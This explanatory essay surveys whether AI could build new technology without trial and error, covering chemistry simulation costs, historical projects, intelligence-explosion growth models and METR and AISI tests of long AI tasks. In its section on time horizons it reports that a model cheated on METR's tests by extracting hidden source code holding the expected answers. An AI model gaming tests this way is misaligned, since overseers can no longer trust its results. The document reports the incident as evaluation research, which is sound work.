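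The first step also took many years. Damian Allis, a scientist at the company, writes in his announcement of *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that he joined its predecessor in 2008 and that it reported the first full set of demonstrations in 2026. Eighteen years is a poor estimate of how long an AI would need, because few people worked on the problem and the original collaboration had less money than it wanted. But the researchers needed new molecules, new equipment and hundreds of trials, and they would have needed all of these even with more money.

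### Why chemistry is expensive to simulate

An AI could skip many of these trials if it could calculate their results. Exact calculations are intractable, as Fodor objected, and chemists' approximations also need much more computation as systems grow, because electrons all influence one another. The most common approximation, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons, and its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the system's size. For a coupled-cluster method that chemists often treat as the standard of accuracy, computing time grows roughly with the seventh power.

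| Size of the system | Cost of the cheaper method | Cost of the more accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

With a million times more computing power, the faster method could handle a system 100 times as large, but the more accurate one could handle a system only about seven times as large. Simulating movement takes even more computing power, because each step can cover only about a femtosecond, so simulating a millisecond takes about a trillion steps.

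The method that needs less computation is often not accurate enough to predict which of two reactions will happen. Errors of 0.1 eV in a reaction's energy barrier are common, and at room temperature an error of that size changes the reaction's predicted speed about fiftyfold.

Cowie and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When their tool pulls back, the carbon stays on the surface if its bond to the tool's germanium atom breaks, and comes away if its bond to the silicon surface breaks. They calculated the strength of the germanium bond as 5.200 eV and the silicon bond as 5.139 eV. The difference was too small to settle which would break, and it slightly favoured the silicon bond breaking, whereas in the experiments the germanium bond nearly always broke. A simulation of the whole movement gave the right result, but they published it together with the experiments, so it wasn't a blind prediction.

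Some commenters in online discussions of titotal's articles replied that rough predictions may be enough. A superintelligence might find better shortcuts or notice patterns in existing data. Chemists already save a lot of work by ignoring the weak influence of distant electrons. Large, stiff parts such as gears are also much easier to simulate than chemical reactions, because no bonds form or break.

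*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of a rough prediction that worked. On bare silicon, the germanium tool left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that would only remove silicon, the researchers shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond inside the tool from 5.213 to 5.488 eV. The bond between the carbon and the surface was about 5.184 eV, so the gap between the two grew from 0.03 to 0.3 eV. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

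The calculation could have been off by 0.1 eV and still led to the right design. An AI that can choose from millions of designs could look for ones with a similarly wide margin. But a self-copying machine needs many reactions that all have wide margins and don't interfere with one another, which leaves far fewer designs. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of 3 or 4%, which would ruin a long sequence that has no error correction.

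Machine learning could also replace some of the calculations that need a lot of computing power, but there are few measurements of reactions like these to train a model on. A model trained on approximate calculations will reproduce their errors, and someone would need to do more experiments to find out where it goes wrong.

In the comments on titotal's article, Kokotajlo accepts that ordinary human science probably won't produce such machines soon. He is more interested in whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guesses about a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials. He expects the main constraint to be either computing power or experimental data, rather than a shortage of good ideas.

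titotal thinks that experiments would be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on human laboratory workers would have to go at their pace, and building an automated laboratory would itself take people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligences with a cooperative nation behind them could build one in a year or two. He admits that his 50% is a wild guess and says that titotal is guessing too.

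### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of brilliant scientists changing the world quickly. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) examined its spending up to the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
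| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, overhead and heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran that laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". German physicists got several things wrong, but Wellerstein thinks it mattered much more that Germany never began an industrial programme.

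These figures measure cost, and a cheap step can still take a long time. But at least for the uranium bomb, the expensive step was also the slow one. Los Alamos had the weapon ready except for its uranium by early May 1945, but workers didn't finish the last uranium part until 24 July. A faster design team would still have had to wait for uranium from Oak Ridge.

A better design team might have made Oak Ridge cheaper. The project tried enriching uranium in gas centrifuges and gave up. After the war, engineers made centrifuges work, using a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants needed. So the industrial effort was large partly because of what people didn't know at the time. But engineers needed years of building and testing to make centrifuges reliable, so better ideas would have meant less construction and more development.

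The uranium bomb is one of the best examples of first-try success. It fired one piece of uranium into another to start a chain reaction. The designers were confident enough in this simple mechanism, and had so little enriched uranium to spare, that they tested only the parts and never a complete bomb. They fired the gun with ordinary uranium and measured how enriched uranium behaved close to a chain reaction. The first complete bomb worked when it was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

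The same laboratory had planned a similar gun for plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg warned in 1943 that plutonium from a reactor might contain an impurity that would set off the chain reaction too early, but nobody could measure the problem until a reactor had made some plutonium. Measurements in 1944 showed that the gun would not work, and the laboratory had to reorganise around a much harder design, which crushed the plutonium with explosives. After many smaller experiments, the first full test of that design succeeded in July 1945.

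Both kinds of atomic bomb worked the first time anyone set one off. This gives some support to the idea that a very capable planner could build a new machine without failed versions. The plutonium gun shows the limits of that idea, because some of the best physicists in the world had foreseen the problem and still needed a sample of plutonium to find out whether their design would work.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

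Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the invention of the aeroplane to argue that intelligence needs feedback in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times). Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He designed an aircraft that was supposed to be stable without a pilot's constant corrections. It crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

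Langley tested unmanned models that flew well in 1896, but the design didn't work when he scaled it up to carry a person. The Wrights learned to control a full-size aircraft by flying gliders for three years before they added an engine. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tried as many as 200 wing shapes.

The Wrights' powered aircraft then flew within days of the first attempt. This fits MIRI's claim that a good planner can do many cheap tests and only a few expensive ones. An AI with an accurate simulator might not have needed the gliders. But nobody could have built that simulator in 1901, because the published data on lift was misleading and the Wrights had to measure lift themselves.

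### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from design to authorisation in less than a year. It delivers messenger RNA, a molecule carrying instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

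| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making doses and preparing the first human trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and US emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Design took less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy for the rest. Some of the delay was administrative, but the large trial also had to wait for people to catch the disease. Its final analysis compared 196 cases among about 30,000 volunteers and found that the vaccine was about 94% effective at preventing the disease. Regulators could have shortened the wait by allowing researchers to infect volunteers deliberately, though people would still have needed time to develop immunity and fall ill.

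The vaccine also supports the other side, because regulators authorised the January design in December. The trials showed that it worked but didn't improve it. Someone willing to use an unproven vaccine could have started as soon as there were enough doses. An AI that doesn't care about safety or permission could skip this kind of test, but not the kind the Wrights did in their wind tunnel, because they needed the results to design the wings.

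The vaccine is less impressive as a first-try success because researchers had spent years on related viruses and already knew how to hold the target protein in the right shape. It was also one of several vaccines that looked promising in 2020, and others did badly. The German company CureVac also used messenger RNA, but its first vaccine was only about 48% effective in its large trial, partly because new variants had appeared. An AI that skipped the trials would need some other way to tell which of these designs was good.

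### AlphaFold and the value of old experiments

AlphaFold 2 is a better example of computation replacing experiments. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, in a competition whose organisers withheld the measured shapes from competitors. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so researchers could look up a likely shape instead of starting with a long experiment.

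This worked partly because DeepMind could train the program on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. The program made more than a thousand predictions for every measured shape. So existing data can contain far more useful information than people have got out of it, much as *That Alien Message* suggests.

The lesson for other fields depends on what data they have. Biologists had a large public collection of measurements, all in the same format and relevant to the same question. Nobody has anything similar for machines that build themselves from single atoms. An AI might use existing data to make rapid progress in many areas of biology but still have to run its own experiments to develop the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. It might instead build something out of proteins, for which it would have much more data.

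### How often technology jumps

These cases are well known partly because they are dramatic, so they can't show how common sudden progress is. AI Impacts tried to find out in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), which examined 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 150 units at once, the jump would count as about 150 years.

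The researchers found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. These were an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, a long-range gun, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, a suspension bridge, the atomic bomb, an intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. They also found 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps.

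Large jumps happen, but they are unusual. AI Impacts found ten in 37 trends, but some trends had more than one and many covered a long period, so this doesn't give a technology a 27% chance of a large jump. If the trends lasted a century on average (an invented figure), there would be one large jump for every 370 years of data. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because some of the trends were ones that people had suggested to AI Impacts as likely examples.

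A jump in performance also doesn't mean that the technology worked on the first try. Engineers failed several times before they completed the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, and it broke down after about three weeks. Another cable snapped in 1865, and a lasting connection came only in 1866. The atomic bomb was a huge leap in the power of explosives, but it followed about three years of construction by more than 100,000 people, which gave plenty of warning to anyone who could see the factories.

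### What human projects can't show

Humans planned all these projects, so the projects show only how many tests people needed. A better planner might need fewer, but nobody knows how many fewer. An AI might have spotted the errors in the published figures for lift without building a wind tunnel. It's harder to see how it could have known how much of the impurity reactor plutonium would contain, and how active it would be, before anyone had made and measured some.

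The past pace of human research is also a poor guide to future progress. Someone in 1600 who assumed that technology would keep improving at the rate of the previous century would have predicted that aeroplanes were thousands of years away. Mechanosynthesis might similarly speed up a great deal if thousands of capable researchers, human or artificial, started working on it. Knowing how the eighteen years before the 2026 demonstrations were divided between thinking, raising money, building equipment and waiting for results would help in estimating how much, but the published papers don't give that breakdown.

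## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Economists and forecasters use growth models, which reduce AI progress to a few equations, to try to calculate how much faster new technology would develop with millions of artificial researchers. Past engineering projects show only how long it took with human ones. Most of the models cover research on AI itself, where better results also produce more and better researchers. They are mainly about whether AI's ability could rise very fast, but each also includes an assumption about how competent the researchers are. In one model, changing this assumption moves the forecast by more than a year and a half.

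### The feedback loop

Let S be the software level, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, doubling S doubles the number of automated researchers that the chips can run. The additional researchers then raise S faster, creating a feedback loop.

The starting number of AI researchers could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic,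 allows for the number being ten times higher or lower, and assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

Diminishing returns slow the loop because researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of S takes more work. The returns to research effort, written r, measure how much more. In the simplest version, r is the number of times S doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of research doubles S twice. If r is 0.5, S doubles once for every two doublings of research.

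Writing C for the total research so far, and choosing units so that S and C both start at 1, this means:

S = C^r

The pace of progress, meaning the percentage by which S grows in a given time, is r times the percentage by which C grows. When AI does all the research, the new research each day is proportional to S, so C grows by a percentage proportional to S ÷ C. Since C equals S^(1/r), the pace depends only on S:

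pace of progress ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the extra researchers and the extra difficulty cancel out and the pace stays the same. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Suppose that S initially grows sixfold a year. With r = 1.5, the exponent is one third, so the pace reaches ten times its initial value once S has grown 1,000-fold, which takes about a year and a half. With r = 0.8, the same growth in S takes more than ten years and cuts the pace to about 18% of its initial value.

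| r | Pace when S has grown 10-fold | Pace at 100-fold | Pace at 1,000-fold | Time to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 times the original | 0.32 times | 0.18 times | 10.3 years |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 10 times | 1.5 years |

A value below 1 doesn't mean that progress stops. With r = 0.8, S still grows tenfold in the first 21 months.

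The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper uses a more general equation with two parameters: λ (lambda), which describes how much faster the work goes when more researchers work in parallel, and β (beta), which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this equation, r is λ ÷ β, and the pace is proportional to S^(λ − β), or S^(λ(1 − 1/r)). The simple form is therefore correct only if λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

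The paper's own calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an exponent of 0.39. The first doubling of S takes 4.5 months, a pace close to sixfold growth a year, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace passes ten times its starting value after about 17 months. With the same r (about 1.39) but a λ of 1, reaching that pace would take about 23 months.

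A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually keep λ at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The estimate may be too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers and caused some of the progress attributed to them. If λ is lower, β is probably lower too, since the historical data mainly determine the ratio between them. In that case, r could stay above 1 while progress accelerated more slowly than the paper calculates.

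### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues take their range from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past AI progress with the number of researchers in three areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. In the simple form, with sixfold growth at the start, an r of 1.9 means the pace rises tenfold after about 13 months, when S has grown about 130-fold. With an r of 1.2, the same rise takes three years and requires S to grow a millionfold. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software on a fixed stock of chips can only improve so much. Nobody knows where that limit is, but the slower path is far more likely to reach it before the pace has risen tenfold.

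The uncertainty within each area is larger than the differences between areas. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation.

These estimates also measure something slightly different from S, namely how much less computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. The number of automated researchers depends more directly on how much it takes to run one. The estimates count only people who published papers in a field as researchers, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. And because computing power was growing quickly throughout, some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. Some ideas only help much when there is a lot of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's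 language models, brings large gains in big systems but fairly small gains in small ones.

Other omissions would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also count a cleverer researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, though METR's later measurement at Anthropic, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), suggests that progress has sped up. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's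 an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but still possible if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

Central estimates of r above 1 are a good reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not to be confident that one will happen, especially since economists have mostly tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, not on sixfold growth.

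### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. Of these, the parameter r accounts for only diminishing returns.

Data limits progress more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics and coding, an AI can produce its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, so it doesn't need more text from the internet. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an AI can change a program, run it and see the result. In biology, an AI would depend more on slow and expensive feedback from laboratories.

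Computing power is harder to get around. The number of researchers can grow a thousandfold while the number of chips available for their experiments stays fixed. Careful thought can replace some experiments, because it helps researchers choose better ones and skip those that would never have worked. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much experimentation it can replace.

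The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. When σ is above 1, staff and computing power can largely replace each other. When it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

The table applies their formula to a laboratory that gets more researchers but no more computing power. It gives both inputs equal weight, and the middle value of σ is invented for illustration.

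| Number of researchers | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | no change |
| 100 times as many | 35 times | just under 2 times | no change |
| 1,000 times as many | 330 times | just under 2 times | no change |

If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs if and only if r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

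They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depends almost entirely on how they count experiments. σ was 2.58 when they used raw computing power, and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

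The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. The price of a unit of computing power fell relative to wages, and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do when they can replace staff with chips. But a single experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, firms spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

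Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in the data, so the data can hardly show what firms do when that number changes. The estimate based on raw computing power has a different problem. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ completely.

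How much computing power limits progress also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. A fixed saving of this kind only raises the limit on how many useful experiments those chips can run. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting from smaller tests, the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips. The objection about computing power is therefore partly about competence, because an AI with excellent judgement might need far fewer large tests than one with poor judgement.

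### Tasks that people still have to do

The equation for r applies once AI can do all the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, developed at Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to calculate what happens before then. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the number of chips and tripling the efficiency of the algorithms would give six times as much effective compute.

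Davidson estimated the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one that can do all of them. The answers to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describe this gap as the most important number in the model. A simulation of the world economy then calculates how quickly investment, better chips and better algorithms close the gap. AI takes over more of the research as the gap closes, so progress speeds up before full automation.

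For example, if the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year after the second year, crossing it takes three.

Davidson's central estimate of about three years has an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to snewman's summary of the model. Davidson also admitted that the model moves workers between tasks unrealistically quickly. When AI automates 20% of tasks, the workers who did them immediately start on the other 80%. More realistic delays would slow takeoff, though he guessed that this would matter more in the wider economy than in AI research.

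Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Chan, which focuses on software because developers can use a better AI system almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Unautomated tasks remain a problem. Chan and colleagues cite newer work in which Davidson and three economists find that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if automation of both chip and software research advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

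### Steps that take a fixed amount of time

A simple formula shows how much a slow step matters. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for something that nobody can speed up, and let k be how many times faster everything else becomes:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

If 20% of a project's time is spent waiting on physical processes, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking can't make it more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

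| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the 20% case, waiting takes up 96% of the project once thinking is 100 times faster. Doubling the speed of thought again would raise the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 4.9 times, while halving the waiting would raise it to 9.3 times. At that stage, an AI gains far more from a plan that needs fewer tests than from thinking faster. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks for the same kind of multiplier for fields such as batteries and robotics.

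AI research has its own fixed steps. The longest is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. If developers need a year to produce each new generation of AI and three months of that is training, faster thinking can make the cycle at most four times as fast. They could get around this limit by improving an existing model after training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

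A fourfold or fivefold limit on the speedup would still allow four or five years of advances every year. It would rule out a takeoff in days for a project that normally takes years, but not a takeoff in months for a project that normally takes one or two years.

### Why growth needn't reach infinity

The equation for r has no fixed steps, so with r = 1.5 and sixfold growth at the start, S becomes infinite after about 20 months. Nobody working on these models seems to expect this, but such a curve can make a sudden takeoff look like a mathematical consequence of r being above 1.

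*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that it isn't one. (His r is a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but its threshold for acceleration is also 1.) In the usual equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

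His main result is that S can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero so fast that their total is finite. For example, generations of 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on add up to two years. Generations of 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The improvements must also add up without limit, though each one can be small. If there is any minimum generation time, S never reaches infinity, however large the improvements are.

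He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months (a limit invented here for illustration), computers would be 32 times as fast after four years and would then speed up 16-fold every year.

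Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks it is by default when the returns are high enough. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the generation time reached its minimum, continue at a steady and very high rate for a while, and then level off. AI companies could report their generation times to give outsiders some warning of how much acceleration was still possible.

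A fixed generation time also delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, S grows 1,000-fold in about 18 months. If improved systems start work only at the end of each three-month generation, that growth takes about 26 months, and with six-month generations it takes about 32. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

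He also warns that when S measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more researchers. Those researchers don't necessarily become more intelligent, so S could grow a millionfold and a new machine might still not work on the first try.

### Research judgement and the date of expert-level AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model how skilled the researchers are as well as how many there are. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. Between those two points, AI has to acquire "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. How quickly taste improves strongly affects how long the takeoff lasts.

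The group's forecasts have moved a lot. The 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the group expected AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The forecasters also use their own judgment alongside the model. With Eli Lifland's settings, the middle run took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, but his own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

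*AI Takeoff* (Ron Bodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapted the group's model by dividing research taste into two skills, "transfer" and "validity". Researchers start with small experiments and then run the best idea at full scale. Transfer is the share of the improvement that remains at full scale. Validity is how well improvement on the researchers' tests carries over to real value, such as a system that is more useful to people.

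Suppose that an idea improves test scores by 10% in a small experiment, transfer is 50% and validity is 40%. The full-scale system improves by 5% on the tests and by 2% in real use. Perfect transfer would raise the real gain to 4%, but without better validity the other 6% would still be lost. (These numbers are invented.)

AI can practise transfer fairly easily by making a prediction from a small experiment and checking it against a large one. Bodkin argues that validity is harder to learn because real value is difficult to measure, a system can score well without being useful, and someone often has to try the result in the real world. The main version of his model therefore lets transfer improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and validity by only half of one. A standard deviation measures how much people differ, and in a normal distribution someone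 three standard deviations above average is better than about 99.9% of people.

| How quickly validity improves | When AI surpasses top human experts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress | February 2029 |
| 3 standard deviations per year of progress, the same as transfer | June 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's median is July 2027, close to the date in the second row. Changing one assumption about judgement shifts the date by 20 months, with no change to the growth in computing power. That shift is surprisingly small, given that validity improves six times more slowly in the first row. The model counts years of progress rather than calendar years, so once research accelerates, even a slowly improving skill improves quickly in calendar time.

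Both rates are guesses, so Bodkin's result shows how much the forecast depends on the rate, not which date is right. His reason for the slower rate is plausible, because an AI that can't tell whether its products are any good until people use them has to wait for those people. But someone who expects AI to learn good judgement from existing records, or from problems with quick answers, could reasonably choose a faster rate. A better estimate would require repeated tests of whether AI systems can predict which research results will prove useful outside the laboratory.

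## Tests of how reliably AI systems complete long tasks

Growth models mostly assume that AI systems doing research will finish the projects they start. Several organisations now test this by giving AI systems tasks that take skilled people hours or days. Most of the tasks involve software, computer security or AI research, where a system can often try something and see the result within minutes. The tests are therefore better evidence about reliability than about first-try success.

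### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the most widely used measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI, which is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

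METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance and odds of 4 mean an 80% chance. The exponent *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

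A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about three hours at 80%. If 16 hours were exact and the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape, the horizon would be a little over an hour at 90% and about four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure is therefore only a rough indication of how much shorter the horizon is at very high reliability.

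That lag may not last long. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the 80% horizon would grow from three hours to 16 in about ten months, and the 99% horizon from four minutes to 16 hours in nearly three years. Today's 50% horizon is therefore not a measure of the work AI systems could do reliably in a takeoff that takes months, though their unreliability may not persist through a takeoff that takes ten years.

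METR also warns against reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-day job. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so an experienced employee might need much less time. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the answers. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. METR found similar exponential growth in those areas, but the lengths of the horizons were very different.

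Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and he cites OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks. He objects mainly to METR's choice of tasks and doesn't show that METR has measured those tasks badly. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

The measurements have also become less certain as AI systems complete nearly all of the longest tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its analysis. The correction cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older systems' results less. A bigger problem appeared in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests (METR, 2026), for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

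| How METR counts attempts to cheat | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | too uncertain to use |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for anyone who wants the task done properly. But a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating.

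METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So the trend has continued past 16 hours, the point at which the older tasks stopped giving reliable results.

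### A simulated exercise with 32 steps

AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks show where in a task a system fails, which a time horizon doesn't, because AISI divides each attack into steps. The best-known has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to finish it, in three of ten runs. In May, a later version finished it in six of ten runs.

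If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of finishing would be the success rate per step raised to the 32nd power. The table shows the rate per step implied by the results, and the chance of finishing a longer plan at that rate.

| Version | Runs finished | Implied success per step | Chance of finishing 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 2% |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 20% |

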